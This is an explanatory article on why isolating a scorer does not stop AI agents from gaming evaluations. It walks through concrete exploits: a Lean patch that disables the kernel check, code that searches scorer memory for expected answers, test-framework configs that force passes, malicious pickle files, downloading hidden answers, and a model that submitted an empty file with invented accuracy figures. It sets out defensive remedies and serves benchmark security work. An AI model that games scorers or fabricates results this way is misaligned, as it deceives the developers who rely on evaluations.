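# Why isolating scoring code does not stop gaming through outputs and side channels

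## What does isolating the scorer protect, and what does it leave exposed?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to complete a task, for example by running code or editing files. Developers usually judge an agent by a score. The agent submits files, a text or a program, and a scorer turns the submission into a number or a pass/fail verdict. The scorer can be test code, a proof checker, a second AI model or a person. Developers use the scores to compare and train agents, and some let an automatic process use them to improve an agent without anyone watching each step.

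An agent games its score when it raises the score without doing the intended task. Researchers also call this reward hacking, and neither term implies that the agent means to deceive anyone. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe it as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it was built. They searched for cases in the records of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US standards institute NIST where they work. On one internal cybersecurity benchmark, agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. By the centre's lower estimate, agents succeeded this way in 4.8% of the logs.

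An isolated scorer is one whose code the agent cannot edit, usually because it runs in a separate environment. Isolation stops the crudest kind of gaming, in which the agent changes the scoring code. Other kinds remain possible because the scorer still has to read what the agent submits and often reports a result that the agent can learn from.

### A sorting program and 100 hidden tests

Suppose a developer has a program that should sort lists of numbers but sometimes fails. An agent writes twenty altered versions of it. The scorer runs each version on 100 test lists that the agent does not see and reports how many tests it passed. A search loop saves every version with its score in an archive, picks the best few, has the agent alter those, and repeats the process. The best version passes 62 tests at the start and all 100 some dozens of rounds later.

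Whether the program now sorts depends on what each test checks. If a test checks only that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, a version that returns an empty list for every input passes all 100 tests, since an empty list has no numbers out of order.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, describes GenProg, which repairs software by generating variants and keeping those that pass more tests. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as correct. It arrived at this version by keeping whatever scored well, without editing the tests or being able to plan to cheat.

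### What isolation means in practice

An even simpler way to score 100 is to rewrite the tests so that everything passes. An agent that works in the same folder as the tests can do this with one edit. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked agents built on small open language models to improve a metric, and the agents tried to change the evaluation code in about half of their runs. Scoring from a clean copy outside the workspace stopped those changes from counting. The scorer needs to be isolated first because, until it is, the agent could rewrite any other precaution along with the tests.

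Operators isolate scorers in several ways, often combined. The mildest is to hold the tests back and copy them into the agent's environment only after the agent has finished. The agent cannot read or edit the tests beforehand, but they run among whatever it left behind, including any software it altered. Read-only test files have a similar weakness. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) traced recorded cases of gaming through each common measure and found that an agent facing read-only files can still change the packages that the tests load or the paths where the computer looks for those packages.

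If the scorer runs under a separate user account and the operator has set the permissions correctly, the operating system stops the agent from opening or changing the scorer's files. The strongest common arrangement puts the scorer on a separate machine, or in a separate container (a walled-off environment) on the same machine, that receives only the declared submission. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses this arrangement. Its scorer runs outside the agent's environment, reads a single output folder and recomputes the expected results on data that the agent never had. Operators may also block the agent's internet access and restrict the requests it can make to the operating system.

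Zheng and colleagues judge that running the scorer in a separate environment takes little work and is very effective. They also name two weaknesses that no isolation measure in their analysis addressed. A scorer may be fail-open, meaning it treats a crash, a timeout or a malformed result as a pass. Or it may accept evidence that does not mean what the designer intended, as with the empty list. Both are faults in how the scorer interprets results, so isolating it does not fix them.

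### The score as a function of what the scorer reads

One formula is enough to sort out which parts of the arrangement a wall can protect:

s = G(y, E)

Here s is the score, G is the scoring function, y is the submission, and E is everything else that G reads. We draw the line between G and E at the isolation boundary, so G includes the scoring code and whatever the operator has isolated with it, such as the 100 lists in the sorting example. E includes what the scorer reads from outside that boundary: the installed software it relies on, the clock, configuration files, run logs, and results saved from earlier rounds.

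Isolation prevents the agent from changing G, for example by replacing it with a function that returns 100 for everything. The agent still chooses y, because producing y is its job, and it may be able to influence parts of E. If the operator returns s, the agent also sees the value of G at a point it chose, and over many rounds it can learn a good deal about G without reading its code.

Misleading submissions come in two forms. Some are plain data that G mishandles. In one of Thaman's test tasks, the agent had to prepare data, train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. In one run, the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script and inferred that it never loaded the trained model. It then submitted an empty model file with invented but plausible accuracy figures, and the submission passed every automated check. Recomputing the accuracy on hidden data exposed the fabrication.

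Other submissions are programs, or contain settings that the scorer applies, so y takes effect while G is running. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a small trusted program, the kernel, verifies. The agent submitted changes to the source files, including a setting that turned off the kernel's check and a "proof" that the kernel would have rejected. The scorer was isolated and its code stayed intact, but it applied the changes, rebuilt the whole project from scratch and awarded the full score of 1.00.

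*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* includes another anecdote in which E was altered. The experimenters stored the ideal outputs in text files and rewarded programs for producing output close to them. One evolved program deleted the files. The scoring function then had nothing to compare against, so it gave a perfect score to that program and all its peers. This does more damage to a search loop than one false score, because the loop has no basis for choosing between versions that all have perfect scores.

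### Tampering with a reward function and tampering with its input

An earlier distinction like the one between G and what G reads appears in the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns to act so as to collect reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) notes that the reward an agent observes comes from a computer program, the implemented reward function, whose only information about the world is a stream of data. The agent can interfere with the program or with the data.

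Reward function tampering means influencing the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains it, so that it no longer matches the designer's intention. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set the score directly. Input tampering corrupts the information the program receives without changing the program. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived. The car stops driving, and the reward function, working as written, rewards it.

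They make the second kind, input tampering, precise with a small grid world. The agent should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. The reward function counts the diamonds that appear there in the view from the agent's own camera, which covers four squares. Each visit to one particular square adds a fake diamond to this view. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four squares of the view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal. In their notation, the observation is O(S; Θ), where S is the state of the world and Θ describes how that state shows up in the data. Input tampering is any action that pushes Θ outside the range the designer intended.

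In the formula's terms, isolating the scorer prevents reward function tampering but not input tampering. Everitt and colleagues argue that the input is harder to secure because a designer can run a reward function on any string of bits and see the output, but it is much harder to query the link between the world and those bits. For example, a developer can run the sorting tests on an empty list before launch, but can't test every state in which an agent might leave a computer.

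They also point out that an agent that shares its sensor with the reward function has some reason not to tamper with the sensor, since the agent needs the information too. Isolation tends to remove that reason, because the agent can mislead a scorer that has separate data and software without impairing its own view of its work.

The empty list fits neither of their categories, because nobody altered the scoring function and it received the program's actual output. Everitt and colleagues treat such cases separately. Even an intact reward function with accurate input may assign a high reward to states that its designer never meant to reward, and an agent that visits those states has not tampered with anything.

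### Why a scorer must read what it cannot trust

An old computer security rule would close the route through y completely. Ken Biba proposed it in the 1970s, and MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for the US Air Force, sets it out in full. Every process and every piece of data gets an integrity level, i, which reflects how much harm its corruption could do. More trusted processes have higher levels. Young's university lecture *Modeling Integrity* gives the strict version as two conditions. A process may write only to data at or below its own level, i(data) ≤ i(process), and may read only data at or above it, i(process) ≤ i(data).

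The two conditions guard against two kinds of attack, which the MITRE report illustrates with threats to a person. A direct attack is like an assault with a knife, and an indirect attack is like poison in food that the victim then eats. Isolating a scorer enforces the condition on writing. The agent has a lower level than the scorer, so it may not write to the scorer. The condition on reading would protect the scorer from anything harmful in the submission y, but the scorer has to read y to score it.

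A scorer therefore has to break the rule on reading in order to do its job. The MITRE report has two looser policies, and both bear on what follows from that. Under the first, a process may read anything, but its own level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. The report proves that, under this policy, information which passes along any chain of processes from one piece of data to another can never end at a higher level than it started. Applied to a scorer, the chain runs from the submission through the scoring code to the score:

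i(score) ≤ i(submission)

By this reasoning, a score deserves no more trust than the submission it grades, however well the operator guards the scorer. That seems too harsh, since people rely on test results and are often right to. The second policy explains how they can, because it lets trusted processes read data at any level without losing their own level, provided each has internal controls that validate what it reads. For the sorting tests, one control could check that the output contains exactly the numbers in the input, which rules out the empty list. Responsibility then shifts from the operating system, which can apply one rule to everything, to whoever writes each scorer, who has to think of the right checks for that task.

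A scorer could meet Biba's strict rule and still score badly. The MITRE report defines integrity as adherence to a code of behaviour and explicitly does not consider whether that code is good. It assumes that someone verified the system before protection began.

### What the score gives back

The remaining term, s, concerns secrecy. Hidden tests work only while they stay hidden, and the scorer runs the submission on them. Lampson (1973) analysed the same situation in different terms in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer wants to use a service, which is someone else's program, on confidential data. The service has to see the data to do its work, but the customer wants to be sure that the service cannot pass any of it to its owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem.

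In scoring, the hidden tests are the confidential data, the submitted sorting program is the service, and the agent that wrote it is the service's owner. Lampson divided the ways data can leak into three classes, all of which exist in scoring. The first is storage, where the service writes a file that its owner later reads. A submitted program might do this if a folder survives from one round to the next. The second is legitimate channels, which exist to carry information to the owner. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, in which the program can encode a few bits of what it saw. He called the third covert channels, which are effects nobody intended as communication, such as how heavily the program loads the machine. He noted that any such signal, however faint, can get through reliably.

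The score itself can reveal information about the hidden tests. Suppose the agent changes only how its program treats lists with repeated numbers, and the score rises from 71 to 74. Without breaking a rule or reading a file, the agent has learned that some of the hidden lists contain repeats.

Lampson proposed protecting legitimate and covert channels by masking, which means that the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. For billing, the vendor publishes its prices and the customer computes the bill, so the service has no say in it. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, while closing the covert ones would slow the system unreasonably. His conclusion about legitimate channels does not carry over to scoring. A bill can follow a published price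 list, but a score is useless unless it depends on how the submission behaves, so the operator cannot mask it. The operator can still use Lampson's less demanding alternative, which is to accept some leakage and limit how much the channel can carry. Reporting scores less often or more coarsely gives the search loop less information to steer by.

The operator also can't be sure of having found every channel. Lampson doubted that they could all be identified rigorously in a system of even moderate complexity, and information about G can reach the agent without passing through s. In another task that Zheng and colleagues examined, the agent had to work out which records in a telecom data set referred to the same customer. It found the task's public source repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. The isolated scorer ran its ten checks and awarded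 1.00. In a different run on the same task, an agent built a real matching program from the data provided and got the same reward.

In the formula, s depends on y and E, neither of which has to contain any trace of how the agent arrived at y, so the scorer could not distinguish the two. Everitt and colleagues show that a reward function that reads the agent's whole history of actions and observations can avoid input tampering whenever some fixed way of acting reliably does the task. They concede that the version in their proof, which rewards one exact course of action, has little practical use, because a designer who could write down that course would not need an agent.

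### When the scorer is a model or a person

So far G has been ordinary code, for which "fixed" has a clear meaning. Many tasks, such as writing a research summary or explaining a bug, have no test that code can run, so the operator may use a language model as the scorer, called a model judge. The operator can seal a model judge in a separate environment just as well as a test script, but the judge receives both its instructions and the submission as text. A sorting test can reject any output that is not a list of the right numbers, but no comparable check separates the part of an essay that informs the judge from the part that manipulates it. This makes the validation that Biba's looser policy requires much harder to write.

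A human scorer is even harder to keep fixed. Reviewers get tired and may change their standards in response to what they read, so the G that scores the fiftieth submission may differ from the G that scored the first. Everitt and colleagues identify a related problem for any scorer that learns from human feedback. If the scorer keeps training while the agent works, the agent can change the reward function by influencing the feedback, without touching the code. They class this as reward function tampering, the same category as editing the program. Isolating the code does not prevent it, because the operator introduces the change when updating the scorer.

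## How can a submission change its own score when it runs during grading?

An operator usually has to run a coding agent's submission to score it, whether it is a sorting program, a repair to a software project, or a script that controls a simulated robot. While the agent's code runs, it can do whatever the process it runs in has permission to do.

A test script for the sorting program commonly loads the program into its own process, calls the sorting function on each hidden list and compares the result with the right answer. The agent cannot edit the script's file, but the running script has a copy in memory, and in a language like Python all the code in one process shares that memory. The sorting function could replace the script's comparison with one that always reports a match. It could also look up the right answer, which the script has to hold somewhere, and return that. Neither method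 changes the file on disk, so anyone who inspects it later will find nothing wrong.

In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the language models o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed more than 30% of its evaluation runs. Their techniques included replacing functions in a running program and reading values held by the code that had called theirs (cited in Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*).

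Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that had to extract mathematics problems from PDF files, write a program that decides whether an answer is equivalent to the correct one, and use it to grade a small language model. The program it submitted contained stored verdicts for the example cases that the agent could see. For other cases, the program searched the running process for the expected verdict. The log of the agent's work shows only files being written in its own folder, because the search happened later, when the scorer loaded the program.

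### A proof that switched off its own checker

This problem can also arise with mathematical proofs, even though a small program can check a formal proof mechanically. A project in Lean, the proof language from the earlier example, is also a program. When someone builds the project, Lean translates each statement and proof in the source files into a fully explicit form. This step runs code from the source files, because Lean lets authors write their own commands and proof-search procedures. The kernel then checks the explicit proof. If the kernel accepts it, Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the store of results that later proofs can use.

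The isolated scorer in that example rebuilt such a project from scratch and gave full marks to a proof that the kernel would have rejected. The task came from Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and the agent submitted a patch, a set of changes to the source files. The patch included a debugging option that turned off the kernel's check, and Lean applied it during the rebuild.

Rebuilding from scratch is sensible because it stops an agent from passing off altered build files as the product of legitimate source code. The agent had tried to edit the saved build files earlier in the run but gave up, and that edit never reached the scorer. But the rebuild did not protect against the source code itself. Zheng and colleagues blame the handover, because the checker's configuration was part of the submission it was supposed to check.

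An operator could reject any patch that mentions the debugging option, but Zheng and colleagues object that this blocks one exploit without fixing the underlying problem. An operator who bans exploits one at a time has to anticipate every one before the agent finds it. Limperg (2023), for example, had already shown the Lean community another way to bypass the kernel. Code in a source file can insert a false statement directly into the environment, where Lean treats every statement as already approved by the kernel.

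It is safer to decide outside the submission what gets checked and how. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, and for high-risk cases it recommends a tool called comparator. Someone the operator trusts first writes the theorem statement in a separate file. Comparator then builds the agent's project in a sandbox, which limits the harm the project's code can do, and exports the finished proof as data. Outside the sandbox, it replays the proof through the kernel or an independent checker, or both, and confirms that the theorem matches the trusted statement. A setting in the agent's source can then affect only the build, so if it made the build skip the kernel, the replay would still reject a bad proof.

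Without a trusted statement to compare the submitted theorem against, an agent could prove something easier under the same name. Rute (2025) had proposed such a comparison for cases where one party writes the theorem and an untrusted agent proves it.

This protection requires a person to write each statement and make sure it means what it appears to mean. It also requires at least one more check of the proof, though this need not take long. Carneiro (2024) reports in *Lean4Lean* that an independent checker ran 20% to 50% slower than the official one and could handle all of mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.

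The operator also has to reject some legitimate proofs. Lean allows proofs that run compiled code to do long calculations, and The Lean Language Reference explains that external checkers can't verify these because they have no access to the compiler. Independent checkers also have faults. In a forum thread, Hanson and GasStationManager (2026) discussed a bogus proof that had passed one such checker, and GasStationManager agreed that comparator's approach was safer.

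A finished Lean proof can be written out as pure data, and a small program can decide whether it is valid. Most software has no equivalent form. To see whether a repaired web server works, for example, the operator has to run it.

### Saved objects that run code when loaded

Some submissions look like data but contain code. Python programmers often save trained models and other objects with the pickle module. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object, and loading the file runs them. These instructions can import and call functions, which has legitimate uses. In an example from *PickleBall* (2025), a machine learning library registers one of its own functions to turn stored weights back into a usable model. But whoever makes the file can have it call any function, and the call happens during loading, before the receiving program has an object to inspect. Security researchers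 have publicised this danger since 2011.

A scorer that loads an agent's pickle file runs any code the agent put in it, with the scorer's own permissions. This happens even if the scorer is on another machine and accepts only that one file.

Zheng and colleagues found this pattern without looking for it. Their annotators sorted recorded cases of gaming by the condition that made each one possible, and 43% fitted none of the categories. About a fifth of the notes on these unclassified cases described a scorer that loads a saved object from the agent. If the notes are spread evenly over the cases, that is a little under a tenth of all recorded cases. The annotators were noting openings, some of which may never have produced a false score.

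The usual remedy is to accept data instead of code. One planning task in SkillsBench, a benchmark of coding skills, originally loaded the agent's plan from a pickle file. Wang and colleagues changed the scorer to compare the plan as text, and their exploit for the benchmark stopped working on that task.

Requiring plain data limits what the agent can submit. If the task is to train a model that labels photographs, the operator could ask for a table of labels, but would then have to give the agent the hidden photographs, which it could label by some means other than the model. Or the operator could fix the model's design in advance and accept only its numerical weights, but then the agent couldn't submit a better design of its own. Loaders that permit only certain functions are a compromise, but *PickleFuzzer* (2026) notes that the existing ones are each tied to specific libraries. Some tasks,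 such as writing a sorting program, require the submission to be a program.

### The Berkeley audit

In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight prominent agent benchmarks. The team built an agent that exploited the scoring without solving any of the tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100% on five benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. The newsletter writer harryfloyd lists SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench among the benchmarks with perfect scores. *Stop trusting LLM benchmarks* (hrbrmstr, 2026) gives roughly 100% for WebArena, where the agent could open a local file containing the answers.

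In a follow-up paper in May, the same researchers, Wang and colleagues, automated the search for exploits and applied it to ten benchmarks, some of them new. Their system directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark computes scores, look for flaws and build a working exploit. Each exploit had to go through the benchmark's official entry point, leave the benchmark's code unchanged beforehand, and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run. The exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, and the system reported 219 separate flaws. Wang and colleagues say that they did not show frontier models using these flaws in ordinary runs, and that some of the exploits might be hard for a model to build.

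They distinguish two kinds of flaw that matter here. In an isolation failure, the agent and the scorer share an environment, so anything the agent altered while working is still there when scoring starts. In remote code execution, the scorer runs something the agent sent, which can happen even if the scorer is on a separate server. The table sorts eight of the ten benchmarks by whether the exploit needed a shared environment. It leaves out WebArena and MLE-Bench, where the exploits obtained the answers. The last column gives the result after a coding agent repaired the benchmark and the system searched for a new exploit.

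| Benchmark | What the first exploit used | Needed a shared environment? | Tasks gamed | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | System programs that the agent had replaced | Yes | 241 of 241 | 228 of 241 |
| FrontierSWE | A score file and programs that the agent had planted | Yes | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
| SkillsBench | Test programs that the agent had replaced | Yes | 79 of 88 | 79 of 88 |
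| SWE-bench Verified | Code in the patch, loaded along with the tests | No | 500 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Code in the patch, loaded along with the tests | No | 731 of 731 | 171 of 731 |
| NetArena | Code that ran inside the scorer's process | No | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 of 5,030 |
| AgentBench | An answer that the scorer ran as code | No | 300 of 903 | 135 of 903 |
| OSWorld | Text that the scorer ran as code, and other faults | Partly | 369 of 369 | 29 of 369 |

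Moving the scorer to a clean machine would defeat the exploits in the first three rows, because the altered programs would not be on that machine. Repairing the scoring code did very little while the agent and scorer still shared an environment. On Terminal-Bench, for example, the repaired scorer put a secret random marker before and after the test output and accepted only the text between them. A new exploit replaced the command shell that ran the tests, so the forged results appeared between the genuine markers.

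The exploits in the next four rows are part of the submission, so a clean machine would receive them too. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to repair real software projects. Its scorer applies the agent's patch in a container, restores the official test files, and runs the project's tests in the same container. The scorer keeps any other files the patch created, so the exploit added a nine-line configuration file that the test framework loads automatically. That file changed every test result to a pass.

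OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, separated the agent from the scorer by running the agent in a virtual machine and the scorer on the host computer. For one task, the scorer fetched a list of favourite applications from the virtual machine and read it by executing it as Python. If the virtual machine returned code instead, that code would run on the host, where it could overwrite the scores of all the remaining tasks.

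The coding agent repaired this fault by having the scorer parse the reply strictly as a list and reject everything else. A similar change fixed the vulnerability in AgentBench. Both repairs were easy because the scorer had only needed data. The exploits that still worked on these two benchmarks afterwards used other methods.

### The scorer as a confused deputy

In the OSWorld exploit, the agent had no access to the host, but the scorer did and used it on the agent's behalf. This is known in computer security as the confused deputy problem, a name that comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. A deputy is a program that holds some authority and also takes instructions from people who lack it. Suppose a compiler has permission to write to the company's billing records and also lets users choose where to save their output. A user who names the billing file as the destination gets the compiler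 to overwrite it. Every permission is set as the operator intended, but the compiler does not keep track of whose authority it is using for each request.

Zheng and colleagues report a case in which an agent had to write a program that generates walking, jumping and running movements for a two-legged robot. The scorer would check these movements in a physics simulation. The submitted program contained a function that opened the scorer's description of the robot, reduced the masses of its parts to almost nothing and removed the damping from its joints. Almost any movement would then pass the check.

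The agent's program wrote to that description when the scorer ran it, but the agent never did so directly. Even a complete log of the operating system's activity would therefore list the scorer as the process responsible. The submission's revision history is clearer evidence of intent, because one revision corrected a file path so that the function could find the description during scoring.

The damage a confused deputy can do depends on its authority, and scorers often have more than they need. Wang and colleagues found that the part of AgentBench that ran the agent's answer had administrator rights and a connection to the software that controls all the containers on the machine, neither of which is needed to compare database answers. Their exploit only changed scores, but it could also have taken over the host.

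Operators can therefore protect the score by running the submission in a process with almost no permissions and comparing the results in another. For the sorting program, a small runner process holds only the submission. The scorer sends the runner a list, receives a list back and compares it with the right answer, which never enters the runner's memory. The sorting function can still return anything, but it can no longer reach the comparison or the answer. Wang and colleagues' coding agent made this change to two SkillsBench tasks, and the new exploit failed on at least one of them because it could not reach the expected results.

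Partial protections within a single process work much less well. NetArena, a benchmark of network management, has the agent write code that analyses a graph, and the scorer ran that code inside its own process. The repairs removed the most dangerous built-in functions and restored the scoring functions after each run in case the submission had changed them. The new exploit instead altered a graph library that the scorer and the submission both used, so that it reported any two graphs as equivalent, and 3,487 tasks passed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent's code needs its own process. They couldn't remove the library, because honest submissions need it too.

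A separate process makes each test somewhat slower, since the runner has to start up and values have to pass back and forth. Using a separate process is also much harder with tests that weren't designed for it. A sorting function takes a list and returns a list, which is easy to send between processes. But the tests in a large software project call internal functions directly and examine the objects they return, all in one process. SWE-bench draws its tests from such projects, and splitting them across two processes would mean rewriting many of them.

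The repairs to SWE-bench Pro moved the program that reads the test log onto the host, cut off the network and made the scorer's working folder read-only, but left the tests running beside the agent's code. The new exploit succeeded on 171 tasks, all in Python projects. It did not apply to the 465 tasks in projects that use other test frameworks.

On the Python tasks, the agent's code could fake a passing test by printing a line to the log. The agent could not reach the program on the host, but that program counted a test as passed whenever the log contained such a line. Separating the processes would have prevented this only if the host program had received the repaired software's actual outputs and compared them with the right answers itself.

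## How can plain data exploit a mistake in the scorer?

An operator can block exploits that depend on code by accepting only numbers or text and never running anything the agent wrote. The score can still be false, because the scorer has to interpret the data and its author may have programmed it to do this incorrectly. The agent then only needs to submit data that the scorer grades wrongly.

Mathematics offers clear examples because the right answer is sometimes known. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies a search loop called AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. In this loop, a language model rewrites programs, and a user-supplied scorer runs them and rates the mathematical object that each one produces. Although the scorer runs code, the exploits described below lie in the objects, which are plain lists of numbers. The exploits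 would have worked just as well if someone had typed the numbers in.

### Joining the dots

One of the problems concerns graphs, which are networks of nodes with links between some pairs. Three nodes that are all linked to each other form a triangle. The task is to find the smallest possible share t of triples that form triangles in a large graph where a share ρ of the pairs are linked. The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already proved the answer for every ρ, and the team wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover his curve of t against ρ.

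AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs. The scorer computed the edge density ρ and triangle density t of each, plotted the 100 points, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area scored better because the aim was to have few triangles at every ρ. Before long the area was smaller than that under Razborov's curve, which no set of real graphs can achieve.

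All the points were genuine, but the mistake was in the straight lines connecting them. If a graph's nodes are split into two equal groups and every pair that spans both groups is linked, half of all pairs are linked and there are no triangles, so ρ = 1/2 and t = 0. With three equal groups, ρ = 2/3 and t = 2/9. The straight line between these two points passes through t = 0.111 at ρ = 7/12, but Razborov's formula gives a minimum of 0.119 there, so the scorer was giving credit for a graph that cannot exist. The true curve bulges upwards between such points, and AlphaEvolve's search settled on points whose connecting lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

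Georgiev and colleagues repaired the scorer with two facts about graphs. Removing links never creates triangles, and adding links raises the share of triangles at most three times as fast as the share of links. If C(ρ) is the true minimum, a graph at the point (ρ, t) therefore guarantees that

C(ρ′) ≤ t for every ρ′ below ρ, and C(ρ′) ≤ t + 3(ρ′ − ρ) for every ρ′ above it.

The new score is the area under all of these limits. At ρ = 7/12, the two example graphs give limits of 2/9 and 3 × 1/12 = 1/4, so the scorer uses 2/9, or about 0.222, which is above the true minimum. This scorer can underrate a set of graphs but can't overrate one. To lower the area, AlphaEvolve had to find graphs that have few triangles, and it then converged on the right curve.

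### Sampling and rounding

The team's first problem went wrong in a similar way. AlphaEvolve had to propose a function that maximized a certain ratio of integrals, which mathematicians had already proved can't exceed 0.411. Computers usually estimate an integral by evaluating the function at many sample points. A function that is tall at exactly those points and almost zero between them has very little area under it, but its estimated area is large. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and scored impossibly high.

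They say that if they tried the problem again, they would accept only step functions with steps of a fixed width. Such a function is constant across each step, so a simple sum gives its integral exactly, and no variation between sample points goes unmeasured. The same restriction had worked well on several related problems.

A search can also exploit rounding errors. Computers store most fractions approximately, so 0.1 + 0.2 usually differs slightly from 0.3. A scorer that checks whether two shapes touch, or whether a function is positive everywhere, therefore allows a small tolerance, and a search can look for objects that satisfy the tolerance but not the condition. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, the team expected the search to exploit such errors with nearly parallel cylinders, so they required every contact to fall inside a box of fixed size.

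Exact arithmetic avoids rounding by storing each number as a fraction of two whole numbers. It is slower, and on one problem Georgiev and colleagues weighed a fast scorer they call leaky against a reliable one that used fractions. Exact arithmetic can also narrow the task. To count how often points lie exactly on lines, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines whose slopes and intercepts could be written as fractions, which excludes some arrangements of points and lines.

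Interval arithmetic is a compromise that computes a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. The scorer accepts an object only if the whole range between them meets the condition. In a problem about spreading points over a sphere, the team accepted any arrangement with an error below 10⁻⁸. They suggest that interval arithmetic software could later certify that an exact solution lies near such an arrangement.

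An operator can also guide the search with a loose scorer and apply a strict one to the result. AlphaEvolve searched for the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns in three dimensions. The team estimates the volume of its best object at 1.84 but claims only 1.81, which they could establish rigorously. A strict check at the end keeps a false result from being reported, but any rounds the search used to improve an exploit are still wasted.

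The team noticed the mistake in the triangle problem because Razborov had proved what the best possible score was. Most problems worth searching have no such known limit, and a surprisingly good score may be correct. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew the complete answer to a problem about the roots of polynomials, but AlphaEvolve's results contradicted it. They inspected the polynomials and found that they had overlooked a consequence of one of the problem's conditions. Another mathematician later proved the two inequalities that the results suggested.

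### An accuracy above 1,000%

A scorer can also go wrong when data arrives in a form its author did not expect. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes a search loop built with GPT-4. The loop starts with a short program, the improver, which asks a language model for better versions of another program and keeps the one that scores highest. The loop then runs the improver on its own code.

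In the main test task, the program receives strings of bits. Each string's label records whether a secret subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of ones, but some labels are wrong. The program has to predict the true labels of new strings. The scorer divided the number of correct predictions by the number of test strings, which should give a result between 0 and 1. But some of the generated code returned its predictions in an array with the wrong dimensions, and the scorer reported an accuracy of over 1,000% instead of stopping with an error.

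The scorer used NumPy, a numerical library for Python, which often stretches arrays of different shapes to match before comparing them. Suppose there are 100 test strings, with the true labels in a row and the predictions in a column. NumPy compares every prediction with every label, which makes 10,000 comparisons. If the two labels are equally common, about half of these match even if the predictions are random. The scorer divides the roughly 5,000 matches by the 100 test strings and reports an accuracy of about 50, or 5,000%. A perfect set of predictions in the right shape gets only 100%, so a search loop would prefer the random guesses.

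The scorer should check the shape of the predictions before using them, and should treat any accuracy outside the range from 0 to 1 as a fault. It should not cap the result at 100%, because the impossible number is the only visible sign that something went wrong. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives an example of a shape check from a more recent AlphaEvolve project. The evolved program proposes the centres of circles, and the scorer rejects malformed proposals before it calculates a radius.

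### When an error counts as a pass

Checking for malformed data doesn't help if the scorer is fail-open, meaning that it gives such data a high score. Suppose an agent must sort 100 lists and return the results in a file. The scorer adds one to an error count for each wrong answer. If it can't read an answer, it writes a warning and moves on. It passes any file with an error count of zero, so a file of 100 unreadable answers passes, as does an empty file.

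A single comparison can contain the same fault. Suppose a scorer fails a submission if its measured error is greater than 0.01. Most number formats include a special value, "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero. A test of whether this value is greater than another always returns false, so a submission passes if it makes the measured error "not a number".

To fix either fault, the author has to make the scorer fail submissions by default. The first scorer should count correct answers and require 100 of them, and the second should pass a submission only if its error is at most 0.01. These changes affect the result only when something breaks.

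The drawback of failing by default is that an honest submission fails whenever the scoring machine is overloaded and runs out of time. An operator can instead record "no result" as a separate outcome and score the submission again. Repeats need a limit, or an agent whose work sometimes crashes the scorer will get more attempts than one whose work is simply wrong.

In a search loop, an invalid object must also score lower than every valid one. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes gave invalid objects a score of minus infinity, but this gives the search no way to favor invalid objects that are nearly right. For the touching cylinders, they found that a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than counting contacts and rejecting illegal arrangements would have.

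Partial credit is safe if the penalty is large enough. In another problem, AlphaEvolve had to pick as many whole numbers up to N as it could, with every pair obeying a rule. The score was the fraction of those numbers that it picked, minus the number of pairs that broke the rule. The fraction can't exceed 1 and each bad pair subtracts 1, so a set with any bad pairs can't score above zero.

### A criterion weaker than the task

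GenProg's sorting program exploited the scorer by returning an empty list. The scorer checked only part of what it means to sort a list, though it made no error of calculation or format.

The server crashes that Hamin and Edelman found at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation are a more recent case. Each task on the centre's internal CVE-Bench concerns a known software vulnerability (CVE is a public catalogue of them), but the agents that crashed the server used a generic denial-of-service attack, which needs no knowledge of the vulnerability. The centre's figure of 4.8% is high compared with those for its other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, they attribute 0.2% of logs to agents that passed tests by disabling checks in the code. Both figures are lower bounds, so the comparison is rough.

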